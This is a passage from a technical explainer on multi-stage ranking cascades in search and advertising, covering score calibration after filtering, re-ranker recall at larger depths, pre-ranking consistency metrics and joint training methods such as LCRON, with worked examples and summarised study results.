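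Recalibration doesn't undo the filter's mistakes. In the opening example, it would change all 500 survivors' scores from 0.6 to 0.36, but it could not pick out the 50 good ads among them or bring back the 450 that the filter removed. It also calibrates the score against the relevance standard, so any gap between that standard and what users value remains.

### The same effect in public data

Public datasets contain only items that a platform showed, so Somani and colleagues had to simulate the filtering. They used 6.7 million impressions from Kuaishou and 16.5 million from the advertising company Criteo. They trained and calibrated a model on each dataset to predict clicks. They then filtered the items with a second model, which predicted long views on Kuaishou and conversions, such as purchases, on Criteo.

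In one version, both models used the same information. In the other, the filter also used information the click model lacked, such as recent history. The filter kept about 10% of the items, favouring either those it scored highest or those it scored lowest. The table shows shifts in basis points. A positive shift means survivors' outcomes exceeded their scores by more than before.

| Data and information | Items favoured | Shift in average residual | Calibration error before refitting | After refitting |
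|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, same information | highest | +41 | 90 | 83 |
| Kuaishou, filter has more | highest | +88 | 121 | 91 |
| Criteo, same information | highest | +39 | 92 | 72 |
| Criteo, filter has more | highest | +680 | 685 | 70 |
| Criteo, filter has more | lowest | −770 | 768 | 53 |

On Criteo, giving the filter extra information made the shift roughly ten times as large or more, about as large as the shift at Microsoft. Refitting the score on survivors then removed at least 90% of the calibration error. On Kuaishou, the effect was small even when the filter had more information, since random survivors had an error of about 90. When the filter used only the click score, the score stayed calibrated, as the theory predicts.

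Even with the same information, small shifts remained, because real models don't use their information perfectly. Somani and colleagues conclude that engineers can't predict the direction of the shift, or whether to correct it, without measuring it. They also warn against relying on the average residual alone. If half the scores are ten points too high and half are ten points too low, the average residual is zero although every score is wrong.

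### Recalibration that changes the winners

According to Somani and colleagues, Brendan McMahan and Omkar Muralidharan showed in 2012 that fitting the correction to the ads that win the auction can become circular, because recalibration changes which ads win. Those ads are an obvious choice because they are the ones with click data.

Suppose a group of ads enters two types of auction equally often, all bids are equal, and the highest score wins. In type A auctions, the rival's score is 0.5 and the group's true click rate is 0.2. In type B auctions, the rival's score is 0.3 and the group's true click rate is 0.6.

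- With a score of 0.6, the group wins both types. Its winning ads have an average click rate of 0.4, so engineers lower the score to 0.4.
- With a score of 0.4, the group wins only type B. Its winning ads now have a click rate of 0.6, so engineers raise the score to 0.6.

More data won't fix this, because each correction is accurate for the ads that won under the previous score. If engineers fit the score to every ad that enters the auction, they get 0.4 each time. But the group then wins only type B auctions, where its true rate is 0.6, so its score is calibrated for the ads that enter the auction but too low for the ads that people see.

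Somani and colleagues therefore fitted their correction before the auction. They say it weakens the loop but doesn't remove it, because the corrected scores, along with new models and filters, gradually change which ads survive. So they advise engineers to refit the correction regularly and check calibration again at later stages.

The method also depends on labels for items that users never saw. Human or automated judges can assess whether an ad suits a search, but they can't observe how long someone would have watched a video that the feed never offered.

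### Scoring too many documents

Engineers often loosen an early cut-off to avoid losing good items. This gives the next model a different mix of candidates, which can worsen its ranking as well as its calibration.

Suppose a search engine passes 100 documents to a re-ranker, which scores four relevant documents and one irrelevant one above 0.8. Engineers then raise the number passed to 5,000. Even if the re-ranker overrates only 0.3% of the 4,900 extra documents, about 15 more irrelevant ones will score above 0.8. Only four in 20 of the documents above 0.8 are then relevant, down from four in five, and all 20 can't fit in the top ten.

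Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, tested five re-rankers in this way. All were cross-encoders or described as such. A cross-encoder processes a query and a document together, while a two-tower model processes them separately. The tests used five academic collections and three business ones, including questions about company filings. The researchers varied the number of documents the re-ranker scored and measured recall at 10, the share of relevant documents that reached the top ten.

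The table gives results for one re-ranker, Voyage's rerank-1, on documents supplied by BM25 keyword search. A perfect re-ranker would rank all the relevant documents it received above the others, so its recall is the highest possible with those documents. The academic figures are averages over four collections and leave out the fifth, on biology, where the results were extreme.

| Documents scored | Academic: perfect re-ranker | Academic: actual | Share achieved | Business: perfect re-ranker | Business: actual | Share achieved |
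|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 67% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 44% | 0.91 | 0.78 | 86% |
| 5,000 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 34% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 82% |

With only ten documents, re-ordering can't change which ones are in the top ten, so the first row is the recall of BM25 keyword search alone. When the re-ranker scores more documents, BM25 filters out fewer relevant ones, which raises the best possible recall, but the re-ranker achieves a smaller share of it. On the academic collections, going from 100 documents to 5,000 raised the best possible recall by about 46% but halved the share the re-ranker achieved, so actual recall fell. On the business collections, that share fell by only about a tenth, and recall kept rising.

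Among the other re-rankers, Voyage's smaller model fell from 0.37 at 100 documents to 0.25 at 5,000 on the same four academic collections. BGE's model fell from 0.37 to 0.34, while Cohere's and Jina's stayed at about 0.39 and 0.41. BGE's model ranked last of the five at 100 documents but third at 5,000, so a comparison at one depth may not hold at another.

On the biology collection, keyword search alone had a recall of 0.63. Re-ranking 100 documents with Voyage's rerank-1 reduced recall to 0.40, and re-ranking 5,000 reduced it to 0.06. Jacob and colleagues shrank this collection by keeping the relevant documents and a random sample of the others. They suggest that re-rankers may work better on documents that resemble a good answer than on random ones.

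The gains on business documents came partly from how weak keyword search was on them. One neural retriever had a recall of 0.825 on its own, higher than any re-ranker reached with 5,000 documents from BM25. Using BGE's model to re-rank 100 of that retriever's results lowered recall to 0.79, and re-ranking 5,000 lowered it to 0.74.

The first version of Jacob and colleagues' paper described a dramatic loss of recall beyond 100 documents. The abstract of their July 2025 revision describes early improvements followed by a gradual decline that can eventually reduce quality, which fits the mixed results better.

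### The dishwasher in the search results

The re-rankers made some mistakes that a simple search would not have. Jacob and colleagues looked at queries on which recall fell when they raised the number of documents from 100 to 5,000. The queries came from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with research abstracts.

One claim concerned blood lactate in Gabonese children with a rare syndrome. The retriever ranked a relevant study of Gabonese children with malaria 6th, but Cohere's re-ranker moved it down to 34th. In 4th place the re-ranker put a description of a combined sink and dishwasher, which the retriever had ranked 4,616th. (The text had somehow acquired the title of a paper about a mouse model of cancer, so it wasn't entirely free of medical words.)

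Another claim was about how a chemical binds to a particular ion channel. The retriever ranked the relevant study first, and BGE's re-ranker put it 35th. The re-ranker's first choice was a study of anxiety in mice, and its third was a trial of exercise and protein drinks for older people. The retriever had ranked seven of the re-ranker's top eight documents below 2,000th.

These examples show what can go wrong but not how often it does. With BM25 as the retriever, BGE's recall on SciFact was the same when it re-ranked 5,000 documents as when it re-ranked 100, so such cases were probably uncommon there. Still, a cut-off at 100 would have removed the dishwasher, mice and exercise-trial documents before the re-ranker scored them.

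### Why distant documents cause trouble

Jacob and colleagues suggest that re-rankers are trained on too few kinds of irrelevant document. Engineers usually train a re-ranker to score a relevant document above several irrelevant ones, called negatives. A cross-encoder processes each pair of query and document separately, so every extra negative adds computation. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a team that trained its retriever with 16,384 negatives at a time and its re-ranker with four.

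Engineers also tend to choose near misses as negatives. These are documents that a retriever ranked highly but that aren't relevant, and they teach the model the fine distinctions it will need. *State Space Models are Strong Text Rerankers* (2024) describes a typical recipe, with seven negatives for each relevant document, drawn at random from BM25's top 100. A re-ranker trained this way has never had to reject plainly irrelevant text, so its scores for such text are extrapolations, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

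The number of documents also matters, because each extra one is another chance of a large error. But that alone can't explain the results. When Jacob and colleagues had every model rank the same whole collections, several re-rankers ranked them less accurately than the neural retrievers did. The re-rankers must therefore have made large errors more often on at least some kinds of document.

This doesn't prove that a lack of varied negatives was responsible. The companies that sell re-rankers don't disclose their training data, and Jacob and colleagues didn't retrain any models to test the idea. They also offer a second explanation, that re-ranking works like an ensemble. The re-ranker contributes different information from the retriever, which helps separate the best few documents even if the re-ranker is worse overall.

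A listwise re-ranker, GPT-4o-mini, which compared 20 documents at a time, had higher recall than the cross-encoders and held up better with up to 1,000 documents. Part of this stability may have come from the first stage, because the system kept the retriever's order whenever the model failed to return a usable ranking. This happened in up to 19% of calls on one collection, almost always because the model judged none of the documents relevant.

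Comparing documents in a list doesn't always prevent a decline. In *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the listwise model RankZephyr got worse on a coronavirus collection as the number of candidates rose above 100, while their own listwise model stayed about level. Their model scores each document within a group, and training pulls those scores towards the ones the documents would get on their own, so that scores from different groups are comparable. Ren and colleagues call this calibration, though it doesn't turn the scores into accurate probabilities.

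### Newer evidence on both sides

Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *SciRet*, appear to report strong evidence against general-purpose re-rankers. They used a model trained on web searches to re-rank passages from coronavirus papers. Precision at 5, the share of the top five passages that are relevant, fell from 0.600 to 0.404 on 1,000 papers and to 0.368 on 5,000.

However, Apurba and colleagues had only 15 queries, and they defined the relevant passages as the top three from the system without re-ranking. That system therefore had to score three out of five, or 0.600, the maximum possible. Re-ranking could only match or lower that score, even if it found better passages. The result shows that the re-ranker disagreed with the first stage, not that it was wrong, as they partly acknowledge when they call their labels circular.

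Tests with independent relevance labels suggest the opposite. In results that Ren and colleagues collected, monoT5, another re-ranker trained on web searches, improved on BM25 for both scientific collections that resemble this one. On SciFact, its score for ranking quality in the top ten rose from 67.9 to 73.1 out of 100. On TREC-COVID, which draws on the same body of coronavirus papers, it rose from 59.5 to 78.3. Both tests re-ranked only 100 documents, so they don't show what would happen with more.

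Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent*, varied the number of candidate documents from 10 to 50. Their re-ranker reads the whole list and selects a set of documents for a language model to use in its answer. Answers generally improved with more candidates, but the gains stopped or reversed after 30 documents on one benchmark and 40 on another. They suggest that the retriever had already found most of the relevant documents by then, or that the input had become too long. They had also trained the model on lists of 10 to 40 documents, so lists of 50 were longer than any it had seen in training.

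With 30 candidates, all eight of the tested re-rankers still improved on the initial search on average, raising the score on research tasks from 54.0 to between 56.1 and 60.1.

Some studies of scale report more encouraging results. Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking*, found that ranking quality rises predictably as re-rankers get larger and train for longer. They used models with up to 150 million parameters to forecast the quality of models with 400 million and 1 billion fairly accurately. But they always re-ranked BM25's top 100 results, so a larger model might do better at that depth and still fail when re-ranking 5,000.

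Seetharaman and colleagues also found that better ranking doesn't guarantee more useful scores. The largest models ranked best when trained to score the relevant document in a pair above the other. But with this method, a measure of how much probability the scores assign to the relevant document got worse as models grew from 150 to 400 million parameters. A larger re-ranker could therefore improve a page of search results while making any threshold on its scores less reliable.

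*LRanker* (Feng, Lei and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use an early filter. It ranks as many as 6.8 million products directly, and on that task its result was 27% better than the strongest alternative reported. It can rank this many because it compares the query with stored product vectors, much as a two-tower retriever does. Feng and colleagues didn't compare it with a full cascade, so their results show that a model can rank an entire catalogue, but not that a cross-encoder could safely do the same.

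### How a weak filter can protect a strong model

On the four academic collections, keyword search (BM25) alone had a recall of 0.34. Voyage's re-ranker had a recall of 0.29 when it chose from 5,000 documents, and 0.39 when BM25 first cut the list to 100. BM25 only matches words, so it is poor at picking the best answer from several documents on the same subject. But a re-ranker sometimes gives a high rank to a document that shares no important words with the query, which BM25 seldom does.

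The early model can provide this protection even if it is inaccurate, as long as its large errors differ from the re-ranker's. This is the same advantage that a cascade has over averaging when errors are heavy-tailed. A first stage distilled from the re-ranker might have let the dishwasher through too.

The filter also removes relevant documents. On the business collections, Voyage's re-ranker had a recall of 0.70 when the list was cut to 100 documents and 0.80 when it chose from 5,000. Passing on more candidates helps only if the best possible recall rises by a larger factor than the share of it that the re-ranker achieves falls. Engineers can measure both by testing the whole system with several list lengths, if they have relevance labels for documents that the early filter would normally remove.

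These results suggest that an early filter may be worth keeping even if the best model could be run on everything with little compute. A similar result appears outside text search. Engineers at the shopping site Taobao found that their pre-ranking model beat their ranking model on large sets of candidates. Adding random documents to the near misses in a re-ranker's training data might reduce its dependence on the filter, but Jacob and colleagues left that experiment to others.

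## Why agreement between stages is not agreement with the goal

An early filter can catch a later model's worst errors only if the two models disagree about some items. Yet many engineers train the pre-ranking model to agree with the ranking model as closely as possible. ByteDance still does this in *OneTrans-V2*, where the pre-ranking part of a shared network learns to copy the final ranking part's predictions.

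Stage consistency is how closely an earlier stage's ordering agrees with a later stage's, whether or not either is right. One measure of it is Kendall's tau, which compares the two orderings pair by pair:

```
tau = (pairs in the same order - pairs in opposite order) / all pairs
```

Suppose the ranking model orders four items A, B, C, D, and the pre-ranking model can pass on only two of them.

| Pre-ranking order | Pairs in opposite order | Tau | Items passed on | Share of the ranking model's top two passed on |
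|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | 1 of 6 | 0.67 | A, C | 50% |
| B, A, D, C | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | B, A | 100% |

The second ordering has the lower tau, but it sends the ranking model exactly the two items that model would select. Swapping A and B does no harm because the ranking model re-orders them anyway.

The last column, averaged over requests, is the Ranking Consistency Score, which Gu and Sheng use to grade pre-ranking models. Computing it requires running the ranking model on everything that pre-ranking receives. This would take too long in a live system, so they also send each request to a separate copy of the system. Others report tau, including Kong and colleagues, who reached 0.60, compared with 0.515 for the COPR method described below.

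### How similar predictions produce different rankings

Two stages can rank items differently even when their models' predictions put those items in the same order. Gu and Sheng give an example from advertising, where the score is the bid times the predicted click rate.

| Ad | Bid | Click rate, pre-ranking | Score, pre-ranking | Click rate, ranking | Score, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
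| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Both models predict the highest click rate for ad 3 and the lowest for ad 1, and both use the same bids. But the ranking model predicts a wider spread of click rates, which is enough to reverse the final order.

To find the cause of inconsistency in a real advertising system, Gu and Sheng replaced parts of the pre-ranking score with the ranking stage's versions. Using the ranking stage's click model raised the consistency score from 64.1% to 95.6%. Using its bids, which the platform had adjusted on advertisers' behalf, raised the score from 64.1% to 85.9%, so the click model was the larger problem. When they trained a new pre-ranking click model to copy the ranking model's predictions, consistency rose to 79.7%, the click rate rose by 6.7%, and advertising revenue per thousand views rose by 5.5%.

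Copying the ranking model's predictions closely may not be enough to preserve its order, because bids can amplify small errors. *COPR* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two ads with bids of 21 and 11, each scored by multiplying its bid by its predicted click rate. If the ranking model predicts click rates of 0.11 and 0.19, the first ad wins by 2.31 to 2.09. If the pre-ranking model predicts 0.10 and 0.20, the second wins by 2.2 to 2.1.

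Their method therefore teaches the pre-ranking model the final order. They divide the ranking model's list for a past request into blocks of ten ads and draw one ad at random from each block. The pre-ranking model scores each ad by multiplying its own click prediction by the bid, and it learns to give the ad from the higher block the higher score. It doesn't have to order ads within a block, which would be too hard for a small model. Mistakes near the top of the list count for more.

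In a simulation on public data from Taobao, pre-ranking with COPR passed on 76% of the ranking model's top ten, up from 54%, and revenue rose by 18%. A method that copied the ranking model's scores passed on 72% and raised revenue by 8%. In a live test on Taobao's homepage ads, COPR raised the click rate by 12.3% and revenue per thousand views by 5.6%. Taobao's display advertising has used it since October 2022.

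Training a pre-ranking model on the ranking model's order doesn't always work better than training it to copy the scores. *RankTower* (2024) reports that a pre-ranking model trained on pairwise order overfitted to that order and did slightly worse than a model that copied nothing.

### What a perfect imitator gains and loses

The argument for imitation is that the ranking model makes the final selection, so passing it an item it will reject wastes a place. If the pre-ranking model agreed with it perfectly, users would see what the ranking model would have chosen from the full list, with a fraction of the computation. The live tests also suggest that the ranking models were better guides to clicks and revenue than the pre-ranking models trained to imitate them.

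But a pre-ranking model that perfectly imitates the ranking model also repeats its every error. Suppose pre-ranking receives two tutorials and four comedies and passes three of these videos to the ranking model, which shows two. The ranking model scores comedies correctly but tutorials 6 points too low.

| Video | True value | Ranking model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Tutorial 2 | 8 | 2 |
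| Comedy 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Comedy 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Comedy 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Comedy 4 | 4 | 4 |

The next table compares three pre-ranking models. The first copies the ranking model perfectly, the second scores every video correctly, and the third has no bias against tutorials but makes random errors of its own. The last column assumes that engineers correct the ranking model but don't change the pre-ranking model.

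| Pre-ranking model | Passed on | Shown | Consistency score (top two) | Total value shown | Total value after correcting the ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | Comedies 1, 2, 3 | Comedies 1, 2 | 100% | 13 | 13 |
| Accurate | Tutorials 1, 2, Comedy 1 | Comedy 1, Tutorial 1 | 50% | 16 | 17 |
| Noisy | Tutorial 1, Comedies 2, 4 | Comedies 2, 4 | 50% | 10 | 15 |

The imitator does better than the noisy model, so imitation makes sense if the alternative is poor. The accurate model does better than the imitator even with the faulty ranking model, because it leaves only one comedy for the ranking model to favor. Yet the accurate and noisy models have the same consistency score.

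The imitator also removes the evidence of the error, because no tutorial reaches the ranking model and no user can respond well to one. As the last column shows, correcting the ranking model gains nothing until engineers also retrain the imitator. Gu and Sheng acknowledge part of this problem at the end of their paper, warning that consistency may favour items the system already shows often.

### What Taobao Search found

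Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Pre-ranking in Large-scale E-Commerce Searching System*, found that a pre-ranking model can be more accurate than a much larger ranking model at the job pre-ranking does. In Taobao's product search, that job is to select thousands of items from hundreds of thousands. The ranking model then orders them, so the researchers argue that pre-ranking should mainly return a good set, and that the order within it matters less.

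Engineers usually measure the quality of the set a pre-ranking model passes on by its hit rate, the share of purchased items that the set includes. But users can buy from the search results only what the live pre-ranking model let through, so its hit rate is always 100% if engineers count its full output. A new model can only match that or fall below it, even if it adds items that users would have liked better. The hit rate therefore measures how far a new model differs from the live one, not which model is better.

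Zhang and colleagues' all-scenario hit rate also counts purchases that the same users made elsewhere on Taobao, such as from recommendations or ads. The search system may have missed some of these items, so even the live model can score below 100%. They match each purchase to the user's most recent related search and discard irrelevant pairs, since a person who searches for "iPhone" may later buy apples to eat. The measure still depends on the platform, because other parts of Taobao chose what those users saw. And because it counts only purchases, it doesn't show whether buyers were pleased.

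By this measure, the ranking model was better than the new pre-ranking model at selecting small sets, but worse at selecting more than about 2,000 items. By the hit rate on search purchases alone, the ranking model was better up to about 3,000 items. This second measure favours the ranking model because its scores had determined which items users could buy.

The two measures therefore gave different answers about which model was better for the items between 2,000 and 3,000. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the live system by passing either 2,500 or 3,000 items to the ranking model. If the ranking model were better in this range, passing 3,000 should have produced more sales. Instead, passing 2,500 produced 0.3% more sales over 30 days. The difference is small and they report no margin of error, but the result supports the all-scenario measure.

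### A better set with a worse order

The old pre-ranking model had trained only on items that users had seen, although users never saw most of the items it scored. For each search, the new model also trained on 10 items that pre-ranking had passed to the next stage but users hadn't seen, and 40 that pre-ranking had rejected. It learned from purchases and clicks across Taobao, and from which items the search system had displayed.

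The table compares several versions. "Order" is the chance that a model scores a purchased item above another displayed item the user didn't buy.

| Pre-ranking model | All-scenario hit rate, 3,000 items | Order | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 85.5% | 90.1% | – |
| New, trained only on displayed items | 87.3% | 89.4% | +0.3% |
| New, without copying the ranking model | 92.5% | 85.1% | +0.9% |
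| New, copying it on displayed items and others it received | 92.0% | 87.4% | +1.1% |
| New, copying it on displayed items only (final version) | 92.5% | 87.1% | +1.2% |

The final version ranked displayed items worse than the old model did but raised sales by 1.2%, so an engineer who judged it by ranking alone would have rejected it.

Zhang and colleagues call this trade-off a seesaw effect. A small model has limited capacity, so beyond some point, learning finer distinctions among the best items makes it worse at separating good items from bad ones in the whole pool. The trade-off applies only near that limit. Copying the ranking model on displayed items improved the order by two percentage points without lowering the hit rate. Copying it on undisplayed items as well improved the order slightly but lowered the hit rate and sales, probably because the ranking model had trained only on displayed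 items.

Gu and Sheng, by contrast, gained a lot from copying the ranking model on items that users mostly hadn't seen. But they compared their model with one trained only on displayed items, whereas Taobao's new model was already learning about undisplayed items in another way. Their pre-ranking stage also chose hundreds of ads from thousands, a much smaller pool than in Taobao Search. Zhang and colleagues accept that copying the ranking model can help in the short term, or when pre-ranking doesn't handle far more items than ranking.

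*A Hybrid Cross-Stage Coordination Pre-ranking Model for Online Recommendation Systems* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at JD.com, another Chinese shopping site, where the pre-ranking model had a higher hit rate than the ranking model for sets of more than 600 items. The engineers tested one version trained for consistency and another that also learned from items rejected earlier in the cascade. Over the top 1,000 items, the first version agreed more with the ranking model, but the second found more of the items that users clicked or bought. In a seven-day live test, training for consistency raised purchases per user by 7.1%, about half of the 14.9% gain from the full method.

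### A filter that never saw the re-ranker's scores

In *When Rerankers Work Together*, Chen, Hou and Rui (2026) tested disagreement between stages more directly, using a pipeline that selects text for a language model to read. Each of 870 long texts contained a sentence that answered a question but shared almost no words with it. The selector could keep at most 30% of the text. The researchers trained a light filter on human relevance labels, without using scores from the re-ranker that followed it.

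| Selection method | Answer sentence kept | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder re-ranker alone | 50.7% | 21.5% |
| Light filter, then re-ranker | 72.5% | 28.5% |
| Light filter alone | 86.1% | 31.5% |

A filter that imitated this re-ranker perfectly would have left the results in the first row unchanged. The independent filter improved them by removing text that the re-ranker would have wrongly preferred. The re-ranker then discarded some answers the filter had kept, so the pipeline would have done better without the re-ranker. But with a different re-ranker, Provence, the two stages together answered about as many questions as the filter alone.

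### Weighing an item's chance of survival

An early stage can take later stages into account without copying their scores. The traditional rule in search, the probability ranking principle, is to rank items by how likely they are to be useful to the user. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Full Stage Learning to Rank*, point out that this can fail in a cascade, because a useful item does no good if a later stage removes it. Their generalised principle is to pass on the set that leads to the most useful final selection, given how the later stages behave. For practical use, they simplify this to a score for each item:

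```
early score = chance of surviving all later stages x user's interest
```

At the last stage, this is the same as the ordinary principle. It also gives the same ranking at earlier stages if every item has the same chance of surviving, or if that chance always rises with the user's interest.

Zheng and colleagues use an example like the following to show how much the two principles can differ. An early stage forwards three of four videos, and the last stage shows whichever of the three it scores highest.

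| Video | User's interest | Last stage's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Under the ordinary principle, videos 1, 2 and 3 go to the last stage, and the user sees video 3, which is almost worthless. Under the generalised principle, videos 1, 2 and 4 go through, and the user sees video 2. Video 4 is worthless, and so slightly worse than video 3, but it takes video 3's place because the last stage won't select it over video 2.

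The simplified score doesn't lead to this solution. Using the last stage's scores as the chances of survival gives products of 0.1, 0.2, 0.005 and 0, so the early stage still passes on video 3. The simplification assumes that an item's chance of survival doesn't depend on its rivals, but here it does. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for real systems, but argue that it works well enough in practice.

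In practice, the early model doesn't estimate the two factors separately. It learns to rank past videos by how far each one got through the cascade, from random videos at the bottom to displayed videos that the user liked at the top. In a six-day test at the retrieval stage of a large short-video platform, this raised clicks by 0.69% and watch time by 0.18%. The videos it retrieved also reached users more often than those from other retrieval methods, with a "reveal ratio" of 16% against 6% for the next best. The increase in clicks is evidence that users benefited, but the reveal ratio mainly shows that later stages agreed with the early model's choices.

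### When survival is a good reason to pass an item on

If retrieval accounts for each item's chance of surviving later stages, it saves candidate slots when that chance is low for a good reason. For example, if a later stage always removes videos the user has already watched, retrieval gains nothing by passing them on.

It can also help an early stage make use of a more accurate later one. Suppose two ads have equal bids, and an ad needs a click rate above 0.2 to win the final auction. At the early stage, ad A's rate is known to be 0.10. Ad B's rate has a 20% chance of being 0.30 and is otherwise 0.02, for an average of 0.076. Ranking by the average favours A, which can't win. Sending B forward instead gives the later stage a 20% chance of finding a winner.

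Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising*, applied this idea by scoring ads in pre-ranking on their estimated chance of being among the later stage's winners. On industrial data, this raised the total value of clicks to advertisers by 4.35% and revenue by 4.59%, compared with ranking by bid times estimated click rate. But their analysis assumes that the later stage's click predictions are unbiased.

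An early stage can inherit a later stage's bias if it scores each item by multiplying users' interest by the item's chance of surviving the later stage. Suppose users' interest in a tutorial is 0.6 and in a comedy 0.3, but the ranking model wrongly rejects most tutorials. If a tutorial survives 5% of the time and a comedy 50%, their early scores are 0.03 and 0.15. Forwarding the comedy is the better choice as long as the ranking model stays the same. If engineers correct the ranking model so that tutorials survive 60% of the time, the tutorial's score should rise to 0.36. But an early model trained on the old survival data will continue to reject tutorials, so few will reach the ranking model and generate the data needed to update their scores.

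Some methods try to remove a system's selection bias from the training data so that a model learns what users like. Zheng and colleagues deliberately keep the later stages' bias in their score. Whether that is harmful depends on how well those stages match users' interests. They collected rare evidence on this by showing users videos directly from five stages of the cascade, bypassing the later stages.

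| Stage the videos came from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 29% | 33% | 34% | 49% | 56% |
| Like rate | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Users clicked on videos from the last stage almost twice as often as on those from the first, so on average the later stages favoured videos that users were more likely to click and like. But the later stages could still reject some type of video that users like, and these averages might not show it. Splitting the same data by type of video, or by how established the uploader is, could reveal such a bias before an early stage learned to repeat it.

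## Training all the stages together

An early stage that copies a later one repeats the later stage's errors, but one trained on its own may fill its output with items that the later stage will reject. Engineers can try to avoid both problems by training the stages together to improve their combined selection.

The usual training teaches an early stage to put items in the same order as a later one. *Adaptive Neural Ranking Framework* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) explains why this goal is stricter than it needs to be. If the training succeeded completely, the cascade would meet what the paper calls the oracle condition, under which every stage ranks every item correctly. Meeting this condition guarantees the best possible selection, but a cascade can make that selection without meeting it.

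Suppose pre-ranking receives ten items and passes on four, and an accurate ranking model then shows the best two. Pre-ranking could put the ten items in 3,628,800 different orders, and only one meets the oracle condition. But 483,840 of those orders (13%) put the best two items in the first four, and they all lead to the same final selection. Training that penalises every misplaced pair may therefore waste a small model's capacity on sorting items it will reject anyway.

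The researchers therefore propose a looser condition, under which each stage only has to keep the items that the next stage would rank highest, in any order. Their method trains mainly for this condition but also gives some weight to the full order, because a model with spare capacity can learn from it.

Wang and colleagues describe one version of the looser condition as both necessary and sufficient for the best selection. It is necessary in a two-stage cascade with a perfect ranking model, but not in general. For example, if the ranking model overrates a poor video and would show it first, pre-ranking breaks the condition by dropping that video, but users see a better selection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes later stages are correct and that this assumption may be wrong.

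### Training for the chance of passing every stage

*Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network*, by Wang and colleagues, drops that assumption. Its method, LCRON, trains the stages to maximise the chance that a good item passes all of them.

*RankFlow* (2022) was an earlier step in this direction. Engineers commonly train every stage on items that users saw, but most stages score very different items, and the resulting bias builds up from stage to stage. RankFlow instead trains each stage on the items that earlier stages send it, with guidance from user logs and later stages. But it updates the stages in turn, without a single training goal for the whole cascade.

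LCRON starts with a sample of items from every stage of a past request. In Kuaishou's advertising system, each sample had 20 ads: five from the original pool, five that retrieval had passed on, eight that pre-ranking had passed on, and two that the ranking stage had selected, which counted as good.

The next step turns each model's scores into probabilities. Training works by making small changes to a model and checking whether the result improves, but a small change in a score usually leaves the same items above the cut-off. LCRON therefore uses soft sorting, which gives each item a probability of landing in each position. An item's chance of passing the stage is the sum of its probabilities for the top positions.

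Let p1 be an item's chance of passing the first stage, and p2 its chance of being among the second stage's choices if that stage scored the whole pool. Then

```
chance of passing both stages  >=  p1 x p2

loss for a good item    =  -ln(p1 x p2)  =  -ln(p1) - ln(p2)
loss for any other item =  -ln(1 - p1 x p2)
```

The product is a lower bound because the first stage removes some of the item's rivals. For example, suppose p1 is 0.8 and p2 is 0.5, so the product is 0.4. If the first stage removes items that would have taken a fifth of the second stage's places, the item's chance at the second stage rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Its chance of passing both is then 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Calculating this exactly requires averaging over every possible set of survivors, so LCRON trains on the product instead.

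LCRON also gives each stage its own loss, which trains it to separate the good items from all the others in the sample. This helps early in training, when both models may score the good items so low that the joint loss provides little training signal. It also makes the lower bound more accurate, because the bound is closest to the true chance when both stages rank the same items highly.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on RecFlow, a public dataset from Kuaishou. In the two-stage test, retrieval kept 30 of 40 videos and ranking kept 20 of those 30. Ten of the 40 counted as good because Kuaishou's own ranking stage had selected them. The table shows the share of good videos that survived both stages, and the share that the ranking model would have kept if it had scored all 40. Full-stage training, a method from Zheng and colleagues, trains each stage on items from all stages.

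| Training method | Two stages: cascade | Two stages: ranking model alone | Three stages: cascade | Three stages: ranking model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 85.4% | 84.1% | 71.9% | 65.7% |
| RankFlow | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 72.3% |
| Full-stage | 86.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 72.9% |
| LCRON | 87.3% | 87.3% | 73.9% | 73.4% |

LCRON had the highest recall, but the choice of settings could matter more than the choice of method. Changing the learning rate and batch size raised the recall of one version of full-stage training from 78.8% to 87.7%. LCRON still came first in each of the four other combinations tested. Removing either the joint loss or the separate losses lowered its recall by only about 0.2 percentage points.

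LCRON also worked slightly better when its loss didn't match the real cascade. Training both stages as if each kept only ten videos gave a recall of 87.3%. Using the true numbers, 30 and 20, lowered recall to 87.1%, because the soft sorting produces conflicting signals when the list is long.

### How an early stage can correct a later one

A later stage usually corrects an earlier one by dropping items that the earlier stage overrated. Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier stage can also correct for a later one. If the ranking model tends to overrate certain ads, retrieval can learn not to send them. The accurate pre-ranking model in the tutorial example did this when it sent only one comedy to the next stage.

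The loss for bad items produces this effect. Training lowers p1 for a bad item with a strength of p2/(1 − p1 × p2). Suppose retrieval has a 50% chance of passing a bad ad. The strength is 0.9/0.55 = 1.64 if the ranking model has a 90% chance of selecting that ad, but only 0.1/0.95 = 0.11 if the chance is 10%. Retrieval therefore learns about 15 times as strongly from the bad ad that the ranking model is likely to select.

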